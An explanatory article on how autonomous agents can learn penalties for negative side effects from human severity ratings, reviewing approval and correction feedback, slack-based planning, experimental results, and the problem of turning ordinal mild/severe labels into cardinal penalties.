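# Ordinal severity ratings and rating-based reinforcement learning for negative side effects

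## What is a severity rating, and why would an agent need one?

A severity rating is a person's judgement, on a graded scale, of how bad an effect of a machine's behaviour was. Researchers who build autonomous agents (household robots, self-driving cars, programs that play games) collect these ratings so that an agent can learn which of its actions do harm, and roughly how much, when its instructions don't include this information. A rating may be a choice among "none", "mild" and "severe" for a single action, or a score for a longer stretch of movement. Either way, a learning algorithm has to turn the rating into numbers before the agent can use it.

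### The vase and the penalty function

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. They arise because designers model what matters for the task and leave out much of the rest of the world. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car, carefully tested for following traffic rules and yielding to pedestrians, that drives through a puddle without slowing and soaks someone at the roadside. The car is doing its job, perhaps optimally, since its model doesn't treat splashing people as undesirable. Severity ranges from effects that users can largely ignore to safety-critical failures that force the maker to suspend the system. The paper conjectures that many side effects lie in between, and most research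 on severity labels concerns these.

A standard example is a robot that must cross a room quickly and may break a vase on the way. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) stipulates that breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor is a severe one.

A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's two coordinates, whether a vase is present and whether the floor has carpet. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here a step in one of four directions. The reward is a number for taking a given action in a given state, and it encodes the task. Each step has a reward of −1, so short routes score best. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a stretch of behaviour, often with a discount that makes later rewards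 count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over chance outcomes, since an action in the vase room succeeds only 80% of the time.

Nothing in that reward mentions vases. The remedy is a second function, the penalty function, which gives each action in each state a number for the harm it does. Anand and Saisubramanian combine the two in a weighted sum:

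R(s, a) = θ₁ · R_task(s, a) + θ₂ · R_harm(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and the weights θ₁ and θ₂ set how much the task and the harm count. Suppose the penalty for breaking a certain vase is 8, both weights are 1, and we ignore chance outcomes. The robot will then take a six-step detour around the vase, but it will go straight through the vase if the detour takes ten steps. Doubling θ₂ raises the effective penalty to 16, which makes the ten-step detour worthwhile too.

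Adding steps to broken vases makes sense only if they share a unit, and often they do not. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give the example of the time a robot takes to push a box and the cost of cleaning the rug it pushed the box across. They rank the two objectives instead of adding them. The agent puts the task first, then reduces harm as far as it can within the slack, which is the loss of task performance the user will accept. The agent still needs a way to weigh one harm against another, because it picks the route with the lowest expected penalty among those the slack permits.

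Designers can rarely write the penalty function in advance. They discover many side effects only once the system is in use, and how bad these are depends on the user. The 2022 paper includes the user's tolerance in its definition of the penalty. The agent therefore has to learn the penalties after deployment, and people are an obvious source of that information.

### Where yes or no falls short

The simplest question to ask a person is whether an action was acceptable, and the answer is often enough. If a harmless route exists and the slack allows it, an agent that avoids every action its user disapproves of will find that route without knowing which of those actions is worst.

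An agent needs to know which side effects are worse when it can't complete its task without causing one. Every road to its destination may have puddles, for example, or a rug may cover the whole floor. Suppose a vase blocks each of two paths across a room. One vase stands on carpet and the other on a hard floor, and the path over the hard floor is two steps shorter. A person who objects to broken vases will disapprove of both paths. The algorithm then has no reason to penalize them differently, so the robot takes the shorter path and does the worse damage.

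Severity can matter even when a harm is avoidable, if avoiding it would greatly hinder the task. A user may prefer some dirt on the rug to a robot that takes ten times as long to push its box. The same user would presumably not accept a serious injury to save that time, but if the user only answers "no" to both harms, the robot cannot tell that the injury is worse.

There is some experimental support for this. In box-pushing simulations by Saisubramanian and colleagues, approval feedback that rejected every harmful action reduced harm considerably when harmless routes existed, but did worse when none did. The paper attributes this to the feedback's inability to distinguish severities. A more lenient rater, who rejects only severe harms, leaves the agent ignorant of mild ones. Asking a person to pick the safer of two actions does not automatically solve the problem either. When Anand and Saisubramanian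 simulated this, the simulated person picked at random if both actions were unsafe, so the choice carried no information about which was worse. This is a feature of the simulation, and a real person could well judge one unsafe action to be worse than the other.

In the same paper, however, approval with a severity label for each rejected action performed about as well as plain approval, and both needed many queries. This held across domains, including two with unavoidable side effects, the vase room and a city-navigation task. The logical case for severity labels is clear enough, but the practical gain may not be large.

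### What people will put up with

All of this assumes that people see side effects in grades of severity, and a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gives some evidence that they do. In the talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian (2021) said the researchers gave 500 people a preliminary questionnaire, then invited 300 of them to two surveys, one about a household cleaning robot and one about a self-driving car. Each survey yielded 183 valid responses. The percentages come from *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), which evidently reports the same surveys, since the recruitment figures and side effects match, but counts 180 valid responses for each.

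About 77% of respondents would tolerate a cleaning robot that sprays water on the wall. For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride from driving fast through potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs, which the researchers had classed as more severe, though neither effect is safety-critical. Respondents still wanted the side effects reduced as far as possible, and 43% indicated that their trust in the car might suffer if the effects did not lessen over time. Respondents were also generally willing to give the system slack, meaning they would let it perform its task less efficiently to reduce side effects, for instance by taking a longer route to avoid bumps.

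The respondents, all over 30, judged described situations rather than watching a machine act. The survey therefore supports the view that severity matters to people, but it doesn't measure how reliably they would rate behaviour they saw for themselves.

### Ways of asking

A severity label places a side effect in one of several ordered categories. Anand and Saisubramanian use none, mild and severe, and note that any number of categories would work as long as the feedback formats match them.

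A single-item rating scale is one question with numbered answers. The annotation guide of *GuardianBench* (2026), a test set about risks that arise when robots follow instructions, has a severity scale from 1 to 5, on which 1 means no injury or damage and 4 means severe injury or costly damage to critical equipment. Annotators rate likelihood separately and score severity assuming the accident happens. This separation is sensible because someone asked only "how bad was that step?" may blend how likely the vase was to fall with how much it would matter if it did.

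People can also rate longer behaviour. In rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues describe in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a person watches a segment, a short sequence of an agent's states and actions, and assigns it to one of several rating classes. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, gives good, bad and average as example classes. The algorithm learns a reward from these ratings, and the agent then trains on that reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the older approach, people choose the better of two segments without rating how good either one is. Unlike a severity label, which covers only harm, a segment rating can reflect other faults, so a robot that dawdles and a robot that breaks a vase may both be rated "bad".

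Strictly, a Likert scale adds up a person's answers to several statements, as in the method that the psychologist Rensis Likert published in 1932, though many people use the name for any five-point scale. For the vase, the statements might be "the robot damaged something valuable", "the damage would be hard to put right" and "I would stop using this robot", each scored from 1 to 5 for agreement, with a total between 3 and 15. Adding several answers lets some of the accidental error in each cancel out, but it requires more questions. The severity score in *GuardianBench* and the 1-to-5 tolerance score that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein collected in their survey are both single items.

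Finally, in a graded comparison, the rater sees two behaviours and says which is worse and by how much, with answers such as "slightly worse" and "much worse". Unlike a plain choice, this gives at least a rough idea of the size of the gap.

### Order and size

Mild and severe are ordinal categories, so they tell an agent that severe is worse than mild but not by how much. Numbering none, mild and severe as 0, 1 and 2 or as 0, 1 and 50 would be equally consistent with the rater's answers. On a cardinal scale, the differences or ratios between values are also meaningful. In a race, finishing places are ordinal, while finishing times are cardinal because they also show how close the race was.

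The agent needs cardinal numbers because it adds penalties along a route and averages them over chance outcomes, and both operations assume that the distances between the numbers are meaningful. It is easy to treat ordinal ratings as cardinal without noticing. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report mean tolerance scores of 3.06 for the household robot and 3.17 for the car, and a mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. That assumption does little harm in a survey summary, but it matters more in a penalty function because the robot acts on it. An algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and discard information the rater gave. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises the usual training method for rating-based reinforcement learning because it treats the rating classes as independent and ignores their order.

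When each route has one vase, the agent can compare the routes using only the order of the labels. To tell whether breaking two vases on carpet is worse than breaking one on a hard floor, it also needs to know what number each label stands for.

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback the agent receives is immediate and accurate, and they simulate the feedback for the vase room. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a study of learning from segment ratings, warns that models developed only on simulated feedback may fail when exposed to the inconsistencies and biases of real people.

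A severity scale with more levels can separate harms that a coarser scale groups together, but it requires raters to make finer judgements and spreads the same number of ratings over more categories.

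## How have mild and severe labels been turned into penalties?

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed that an agent learn its penalty function after deployment and then plan its task again. In the three-step procedure described in the 2022 journal article by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent collects feedback on its actions, fits a model that predicts the penalty for any action in any state, and computes a new policy that prioritizes the task over avoiding side effects.

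### From answers to numbers

In the most informative kind of feedback, the agent picks a state and an action at random, and a person replies with the exact penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as an ideal, since few people could give such numbers reliably. A person can more easily approve or reject an action, correct the agent while it works, or demonstrate the task. These kinds of feedback don't include numbers, so the algorithm assigns a penalty of 0 to acceptable actions and a constant, k, to unacceptable ones. The researchers set k to the largest penalty in the problem.

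Under this rule, when a person stops the agent and names a better action, the algorithm treats that action as acceptable and every other action in that state as unacceptable. If every action does harm, the person names the least harmful one, which gets a penalty of 0. The agent learns which action is best in that state, but it cannot tell from its records whether it can avoid harm there.

No one can answer questions about every action in every state, so the second step estimates the penalties for the rest. The researchers train a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, to predict the penalty from a few features of the state. In the box-pushing task, these features are whether the agent is pushing the box and what kind of surface it is on. They don't include coordinates, so an answer about a rug in one corner applies to the same kind of rug everywhere.

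The features must include whatever makes a harm mild or severe. Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the features in a box-pushing task, and the puddles and pedestrians from those in a driving task. The agent then received conflicting answers about situations that looked identical to it, and it became worse at avoiding side effects. More careful raters would not have solved this, because the remaining features could not distinguish the cases.

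### Task first, within a slack

For the third step the researchers use a lexicographic Markov decision process, a planning problem whose objectives have a strict order of priority. The planner solves the task alone, discards the actions that would set the task back too far, and chooses among the rest to minimise the expected penalty. An action a remains available in state s if

max Q_task(s, a′) − Q_task(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

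Q_task(s, a) is the agent's expected return on the task if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The maximum is over all actions a′ in that state, and δ is the slack. The discount factor γ, 0.95 in the experiments, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

The factor (1 − γ) converts an allowance for the whole task into an allowance per step. An agent that gives up η at every step loses a total of η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ). Setting η to (1 − γ)δ therefore keeps the total loss within δ.

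A slack of 10 allows a loss of only 0.5 at any one step, so the formula can rule out a detour whose total loss is far below 10. For example, if the goal is six steps away and sidestepping a rug makes the route two steps longer, the sidestep loses about 1.4 in discounted terms. All of that loss falls in one state, so the formula rules the sidestep out.

A user can set the slack directly. Saisubramanian and colleagues also give an algorithm for when the agent knows which actions cause side effects, which finds the smallest slack that would let it avoid them all. The algorithm solves the task, deletes every action that has a side effect, and solves the task again. The slack is the difference between the two expected returns. If the fastest route takes 12 minutes and the fastest route without side effects takes 15, the slack is 3 minutes, ignoring discounting.

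Sometimes the deletion leaves no route to the goal. The algorithm then returns an infinite slack, which means that no amount of extra time would make the task harmless. Unlimited slack would let the agent neglect the task, so the user has to choose a finite value. In their experiments with unavoidable side effects, the researchers used 15% of the task's expected cost, because the algorithm's answers for avoidable side effects had typically been within 15%.

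Severity doesn't affect the slack calculation. The algorithm deletes mild and severe actions alike, so it would allow the same delay to keep a rug clean as to prevent something much worse. The agent will also use all of its slack for a small reduction in penalty. In one example from the article, an agent can give up a quarter of its expected reward and incur a penalty of 3, or give up half and incur none. If the slack allows it, the agent gives up half, which many users would consider a bad trade. In the experiments, though, the computed slack was modest. When the researchers varied it from 40% to 100% of the computed value, penalties tended to fall as the slack grew, while performance on the task barely changed.

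### Strict and lenient raters

Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated both a strict rater, who rejects every harmful action, and a lenient one, who rejects only severe harms. With a true penalty of 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one, k is 10, and the agent learns the following penalties:

| Side effect | True penalty | Learned from strict approval | Learned from lenient approval |
|---|---|---|---|
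| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an agent must push a box over either three squares of mild harm or two squares of severe harm, and the slack permits both routes. The true penalties are 15 for the mild route and 20 for the severe route, so the mild route is better. After strict approval, the agent calculates penalties of 30 and 20 and takes the severe route. After lenient approval, it calculates 0 and 20 and correctly takes the mild route.

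Lenient approval causes different mistakes. If the mild route has five squares, its true penalty is 25, but the agent still calculates a penalty of 0 and takes it. The agent also has no reason to make even a short detour around a mild harm.

Using two thresholds together would distinguish all three levels, since an action that only the strict rater rejects must be mild. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that their framework could use richer forms of approval, with a separate penalty for each severity level, but they tested only the two simple kinds.

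### Boxes and puddles

The tests used a penalty of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones. They covered two simulated domains, each with five maps on a 15-by-15 grid, and the results were averaged over 100 trials. In the box-pushing domain, every action takes one unit of time, and pushing the box over certain surfaces causes a mild or severe side effect. In the driving domain, a move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which is severe if a pedestrian is nearby and mild otherwise.

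When harmless routes existed, strict approval and exact penalties both reduced harm considerably with 500 queries, though that is a lot to ask one person about a grid of 225 squares. Corrections needed fewer queries because each one also gave the agent an alternative action. Lenient approval did less well. Demonstrations did not always reduce harm, even with a larger budget, because they gave the agent no information about states the demonstrator hadn't visited.

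The researchers could test unavoidable side effects only in the box-pushing domain, because in the driving domain the car can always slow down for a puddle. Strict approval did poorly on maps with no harmless path, as the arithmetic above would suggest, while exact penalties, corrections and lenient approval did about as well on those maps as on the others. The evidence for strict approval's weakness comes from this one domain, which has two levels of severity.

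Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared their method with one that subtracts a weighted measure of harm from the task reward. The latter did poorly with a learned model of side effects but much better with a perfect model, sometimes performing nearly as well as an agent that knew all the penalties from the start.

### Labels that reach the agent

Anand and Saisubramanian let the rater state the severity. In annotated approval, the rater labels each rejected action as mild or severe. In annotated corrections, the rater stops the agent, gives a better action and labels the action the agent was about to take. A random forest then learns to predict a label of none, mild or severe for each action in each state, and the algorithm converts these labels to penalties of 0, 5 and 10, respectively.

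The 2022 method predicted the penalty directly. Predicting the label first lets a user who disagrees with the penalties of 5 and 10 change them without collecting new labels or retraining the classifier.

How the penalties affect behaviour also depends on the planner. Under task-first planning, only their ratio matters, so penalties of 50 and 100 would produce the same behaviour as 5 and 10. In Anand and Saisubramanian's weighted sum, their size matters too. With both weights set to 1 and penalties of 5 and 10, the agent will take up to five extra steps to avoid a mild harm and up to ten to avoid a severe one.

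When penalties are summed over steps, even the penalty for a harmless step matters. The workshop paper *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) used penalties of 1, 5 and 10 for no, mild and severe side effects. Each step also has a penalty of 1, so a harmless step adds 2 to the total and a step with a mild side effect adds 6. Avoiding the mild side effect is therefore worth only two extra harmless steps.

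If a person rejects an action without rating its severity, the algorithm labels it severe. This is a cautious default when the agent has a harmless alternative, but when every option does some harm, it repeats the error of strict approval. The default can also make the labels inconsistent, because the agent switches between feedback formats as it learns. A mild harm may get a penalty of 5 or 10 depending on which format the agent used to ask about it.

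The agent decides where to ask for feedback by finding states where its predictions disagreed with earlier feedback. In the 2026 journal version, Anand, Saisubramanian and three co-authors measure this disagreement by counting how often each label occurs among a state's actions, in the predictions and in the feedback. They compare the two sets of frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the agent predicted no harm from any of four actions and the feedback labels one of them severe, the divergence rises and the agent asks more about similar states. However, the divergence ignores the order of the labels, so missing a severe harm counts the same as missing a mild one. It also compares only frequencies, so a prediction that attaches the one severe label to the wrong action would show no divergence.

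### Four simulated domains

The 2024 version of the study had four domains, including the vase room. In city navigation, crossing grass is a mild side effect and crossing grass with puddles is a severe one. In a box-pushing task from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety tests, the agent can avoid harm by wrapping the box first, at a cost of 1. In Freeway, an Atari game, a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and every collision counts as severe.

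The classifier has little to learn in the first two domains, the vase room and city navigation, because each has only three distinct combinations of features. In the vase room, these are no vase, a vase on carpet and a vase on a hard floor. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a classifier would learn severity in a cluttered house.

Anand and Saisubramanian report that adaptive selection, their method of choosing where and how to ask, incurred penalties similar to or lower than those of the rival methods. One rival, reward inference, chooses among formats using an estimate of how reliably the person answers in each. The 2026 version omits Freeway and gives these average costs of completing the task, with a query budget of 400 for the learning methods:

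| Domain | No learning | Reward inference | Adaptive selection | Full knowledge of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | 36.11 | 40.10 | 64.80 | 51.37 |
| Vase room | 36.00 | 37.42 | 52.68 | 54.46 |
| Box-pushing | 39.82 | 42.15 | 48.32 | 44.62 |

In navigation, Anand and Saisubramanian's method raised the cost by 79% compared with an agent that ignored side effects, while full knowledge of the penalties raised it by only 42%. Their conclusion that the method does not substantially affect task performance is therefore generous. A weighted sum has no slack to cap the delay, so an agent that overestimates the harm can take very long detours.

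The workshop paper reports mild and severe harms separately. In the vase room with unavoidable side effects, an agent that learned nothing caused an average of 6.78 mild harms and 4.83 severe ones. Reward inference removed most of the mild harms but left severe ones about as frequent, with averages of 0.82 and 5.14. Adaptive selection reduced the averages to 0.66 mild and 1.33 severe.

These results come from a mixture of formats, so they don't isolate the value of a severity label. Comparing corrections with and without labels is a better test, and the workshop paper does this using F1 scores. These run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a classifier finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms. In the same vase room, plain corrections scored 0 for mild harms and 0.50 for severe ones, while annotated corrections scored 1.00 and 0.86. Plain corrections had to score 0 for mild harms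 because they never produce a mild label, but nothing guaranteed the improvement on severe harms. Annotated approval, however, scored 0 for mild harms in every domain where the researchers tried it.

Better predictions don't always lead to better behaviour. In the workshop paper's box-pushing domain, adaptive selection scored 0 at predicting severe harms, yet the agent caused neither mild nor severe harm. The agent could wrap the box before pushing it, which removes the need to predict which surface would be worse.

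In Freeway, class imbalance made a poor classifier look good. The data contained about 300,000 states without harm and about 4,000 with severe harm. A classifier trained on records of where human players looked was 98.68% accurate, but its F1 score for severe harm was 0. Always predicting "no harm" would be just as accurate. The task costs are also puzzling, because the agent with full knowledge of the penalties had a cost of 3,759.8, more than twice the 1,726.5 of adaptive selection. It had fewer collisions, 3.6 against 6.0, but at 10 points each that lowers its penalty by only 24 points, so its policy was evidently not the best one for the combined objective.

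### Who chose the numbers, and who gave the labels?

The researchers chose all of these penalties and did not ask people in any of the experiments whether a severe harm was twice as bad as a mild one. Whether an ordering could justify that ratio is a separate question. Programs supplied the feedback in the simulated grid domains, and the researchers assumed it was accurate. For example, when Anand and Saisubramanian's simulated person chose a safe action, the choice varied only among actions that really were safe.

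An agent that learned the labels correctly planned with penalties of 5 and 10, and the researchers used the same penalties to measure its harm. This is a fair test of whether an agent can recover a penalty function that the experimenters have hidden from it, but it does not test whether the penalties match what a user cares about. A user who thought a severe harm fifty times as bad as a mild one might rank the methods differently.

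The 2026 version adds trials with people. Twelve participants gave feedback to a simulated agent in a pilot study, and another 30 trained a real robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box across a table of obstacles. Those 30 could approve an action, correct it, pick the safer of two or demonstrate a safe one. They could not label severity, so the study did not test annotated approval or annotated corrections with the robot arm. The researchers had instead decided in advance which collisions were mild, such as hitting a fragile object with the toy, and which were severe, such as hitting it with the box.

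The study provides evidence that the choice of questions matters when real people answer them. The average penalty was 3.83 with adaptive selection, 10.50 when participants could only give demonstrations, and 11.55 when the robot asked about randomly chosen states. Reward inference averaged 5.00, which is 1.17 more than adaptive selection. The standard error of the adaptive result was slightly larger than that gap, at 1.21, so its advantage over reward inference is uncertain.

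## Does knowing which harm is worse say how much worse it is?

In their experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues used penalties of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones, but 1 and 10, or 5 and 50, would fit the same labels. An agent that plans with a different pair can behave quite differently, even if the ratings stay the same.

### Three mild harms or one severe one

Suppose an agent has two routes to its goal, both within the slack. Route A causes three mild harms and route B causes one severe harm.

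| Mild penalty | Severe penalty | Total for route A | Total for route B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 | A |

The severity ratio is the penalty for a severe harm divided by the penalty for a mild one. It determines how many mild harms the agent will do to avoid one severe harm. With a ratio of 2, the agent will do one mild harm to avoid a severe one, is indifferent at two, and refuses at three. With a ratio of 10, it will do as many as nine.

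The ratio between the penalties also determines how the agent treats risk. Suppose one action certainly does a mild harm, while another has a 20% chance of doing a severe harm and otherwise does no harm. If the penalties are 5 for mild and 10 for severe, the risky action has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 5, so the agent takes the risk. If the severe penalty is 50, the expected penalty is 10, and the agent does the mild harm instead. The agent's choice changes at a ratio of 1/p, where p is the probability of severe harm, so here it changes at 5. An agent with a ratio of 2 will therefore accept a 49% chance of a severe harm to avoid one certain mild harm, which few people would want if "severe" included injuries.

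Rewards raise the same difficulty as penalties. In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) gives an example where an agent can repeat a steady action for a small reward or take a bolder action for a big one. Half the time, the bold action leads to a state where the agent must spend a step earning nothing. The discount factor is 0.5. If the big, small and zero rewards are 2, 1 and 0, always taking the bold action is best, with a return of 3.2 against 2 for the steady action. If they are 10, 9 and 0, the steady action is best, with a return of 18 against 16. The order of the rewards is the same in both cases, but in the second the big reward is too close to the small one to make up for the steps that earn nothing.

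### What the numbers have to mean

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can change without changing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, the numbers can change in any way that keeps their order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, one can only multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant. On a ratio scale, such as weight, one can only multiply by a positive constant, because zero has a fixed meaning.

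A statistic suits a scale if these permitted changes don't affect the conclusions drawn from it. Unlike the mean, the median suits ordinal data, since the middle case stays in the middle however one stretches the scale. Stevens wrote that, strictly, nobody should average ordinal data, but he allowed the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to useful results. The error from averaging depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are.

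By Stevens's classification, an agent that adds up penalties along routes of different lengths needs a ratio scale. Multiplying every penalty by ten changes nothing under task-first planning, but adding a constant to every penalty, including the penalty for doing no harm, would make long harmless routes look harmful. If the labels are none, mild and severe, and "none" is fixed at zero, designers still need to find the severity ratio, which is how many times worse severe harm is than mild harm. With four levels of harm instead of two, they need to find three ratios. The order of the labels doesn't determine these ratios, so designers need other information, such as raters' answers to further questions or the pattern of their mistakes.

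### Multiplying ranks in risk matrices

Safety engineers have long combined ordinal ratings of severity with ratings of likelihood in risk matrices, which are tables that assign a priority to each combination. Cox (2008) reports in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that organisations use them in areas such as terrorism, highway construction and climate change, and that standards such as US Military Standard 882C have encouraged their use. Cox also observed that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

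A common way to fill in a risk matrix is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. Suppose a household robot may drop a plate (likelihood 4, severity 2) or start a fire (likelihood 1, severity 5). The products are 8 and 5, so the plate gets priority. But if we square the severity scores, which preserves their order, the products become 16 and 25, and the fire gets priority. Both calculations fit the severity ratings equally well, because the ratings only rank the harms. If the robot has a 50% chance of breaking a $20 plate and a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of fire damage, the expected losses are $10 and $100, so the original scores put the wrong risk first.

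A table can misrank hazards even without multiplication, because each category covers a range. Suppose "occasional" means a probability between 1% and 10%, "likely" means anything higher, and "moderate" damage means $10,000 to $100,000. A 9% chance of losing $90,000 is occasional and moderate, with an expected loss of $8,100. An 11% chance of losing $11,000 is likely and moderate, with an expected loss of $1,210. Any table that ranks likely hazards above occasional ones of the same severity puts these two in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes an example from Cox in which a matrix built on the military standard reverses the ranking of two fuel-leak hazards in this way.

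An agent that plans with real probabilities avoids half of the problem, since a 20% chance is twice a 10% chance. But an arbitrary severity scale can still reverse a decision by itself, as it did in the choice between the certain mild harm and the risky action.

### When the order is enough

Many decisions don't depend on the severity ratio. If a harmless route is within the slack, it is best whatever the penalties. If the agent can do only one kind of harm, the size of the penalty doesn't matter either, because the agent does that harm as rarely as the slack allows. Similarly, Weng proves that if a problem has only one non-zero reward value, its size doesn't affect which policy is best. Both penalty cases assume task-first planning, because a weighted sum also trades off harm against the cost of each step.

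Order can also settle a choice between harmful routes. Write m for the mild penalty and s for the severe one, and count the harms on a route at two thresholds: N₁ is the number that are mild or worse, and N₂ is the number that are severe. Then

total penalty = m · N₁ + (s − m) · N₂

Whatever the exact penalties, m and s − m are both positive, so a route with no more harms than another at either threshold can't have a higher total penalty. This relation is first-order stochastic dominance. For example, a route with three mild harms and one severe harm dominates a route with two of each. Both have four harms that are mild or worse, but the first has only one severe harm. It is better at any severity ratio above 1, even though it causes more mild harms. With uncertain outcomes, the agent can compare the expected number of harms at each threshold in the same way.

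Dominance is safe but, as Weng points out, it often can't rank the options. Route A has three harms that are mild or worse, none of them severe, while route B has a single severe harm, so neither dominates. Neither option dominates in the risky case either, because the certain mild harm has expected counts of 1 for mild or worse and 0 for severe, while the gamble has 0.2 for both. Dominance leaves open exactly the decisions in which the agent must accept more mild harm to reduce severe harm.

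### Severe harms first

An agent can settle those decisions without a ratio by giving severe harms absolute priority. It first minimises the expected number of severe harms and considers mild ones only to break ties. It then picks route A, and it picks the certain mild harm over the gamble. Many people would probably agree with both choices, and some would say that no number of dirty rugs could justify an injury.

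This rule sets no limit on how many mild harms the agent will do to avoid a severe one. Weng objects to the equivalent rule for rewards because a single top reward would beat a hundred of the next best kind. The objection is stronger when probabilities are involved. Given a choice between a thousand certain mild harms and a one-in-a-million chance of a single severe harm, the agent does the thousand mild harms. An agent with a fixed severity ratio would do this only if the ratio were above a billion. In practice, almost anything a robot does carries some tiny chance of serious damage, and two routes will rarely carry exactly the same chance. Mild harms affect the agent's choice only when those chances are equal, so they would almost never matter.

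A designer could soften the rule with a slack. The planning framework that Saisubramanian and colleagues use can handle more than two ranked objectives, with a slack on each except the last. Severe and mild harms could be separate objectives, with a slack of, say, 0.001 expected severe harms. This would stop the agent from causing a thousand mild harms to remove a one-in-a-million risk of a severe one. But the agent might use the whole slack to avoid a single mild harm, just as it might use the whole slack on the task for a small gain. The user would also still have to choose a number, though an acceptable probability may be easier to think about than a severity ratio.

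Absolute priority also conflicts with one of the assumptions behind adding penalties at all. Weng considers preferences over how many times each level of reward occurs, and imposes three conditions:

- The preferences can compare any two sets of counts, without going round in circles.
- Adding the same outcomes to both sides doesn't change which side is better.
- Any advantage, repeated often enough, can outweigh any other difference.

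Weng proves that preferences satisfy all three conditions exactly when one can represent them by giving each level a number and adding the numbers up. Absolute priority breaks the third condition, since it means no number of mild harms outweighs a severe one. People who accept all three conditions are committed to some severity ratio, even if they can't state it. The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist, but knowing the order of the levels is not enough to find them.

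Other rules that use only the order also have problems. One rule compares random steps from two policies and prefers the policy that does better more often. Weng adapts an example in which this rule's preferences form a cycle. Suppose level 1 is the best outcome and level 5 the worst. Policy P produces level 2 on 51% of steps and level 5 on the rest, policy Q always produces level 3, and policy R produces level 1 on 49% of steps and level 4 on the rest. P beats Q 51% of the time and Q beats R 51% of the time, but R beats P about 74% of the time.

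*Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (Weng) proposes a criterion that compares quantiles, such as the median outcome, instead of adding numbers. In the risky case, the median favours the gamble, because its middle outcome is no harm. The 90th percentile, counting from the best outcome to the worst, favours the certain mild harm, because the gamble's outcome at that point is severe. The designer avoids choosing a ratio but must choose a quantile, and that choice determines which option is preferred. Under a median rule, a 49% chance of severe harm would have no effect on the decision.

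Weng's own solution in the 2011 paper is to compare policies with a reference point, such as an acceptable path for a robot through dangerous terrain. The agent maximises how often its outcomes are better than outcomes drawn from the reference. For harms, this means the penalty for a mild harm equals the number of mild harms in the reference, and the penalty for a severe harm equals the number of mild and severe harms combined. A reference path with four mild harms and one severe harm gives penalties of 4 and 5, a ratio of 1.25. A path with one mild harm and four severe harms gives penalties of 1 and 5, a ratio of 5. The agent would choose route B with the first reference and route A with the second. The method has a clear interpretation, but the person who picked the reference path may not have realised that they were also choosing a severity ratio.

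### Can one treat the scale as cardinal anyway?

Researchers who study happiness have argued about a similar problem for decades. They ask people to choose among ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", number the answers and compare group averages. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argued that such data almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. They reversed the standard results on nine prominent topics, including the effects of marriage, disability and national income, using transformations of the happiness scale that they considered plausible.

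Bond and Lang's empirical appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), gives the exact condition under which answers on an ordered three-point scale are enough to show that group A has a higher average than group B. Nobody in A may give the lowest answer, nobody in B may give the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer must be at least the share of B giving the middle one. None of their data met this condition.

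The condition is so strict because people who give the same answer may differ in happiness, and the top and bottom categories have no outer limit. The same may be true of severity labels. Dominance works if every severe harm is equally bad, but if the label covers both a broken heirloom and a house fire, a route with fewer severe harms could still be worse.

Reversing a result sometimes requires stretching the scale a lot. In US survey data from 1973 to 2006, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose, if happiness followed a normal distribution each year. Bond and Lang reversed this relation by stretching the lower end of the scale, so that differences among unhappy people counted for more. The relation changed sign at a skewness parameter of 0.68, but the reversed relation became statistically significant at the 5% level only at 2.25, a much stronger stretch.

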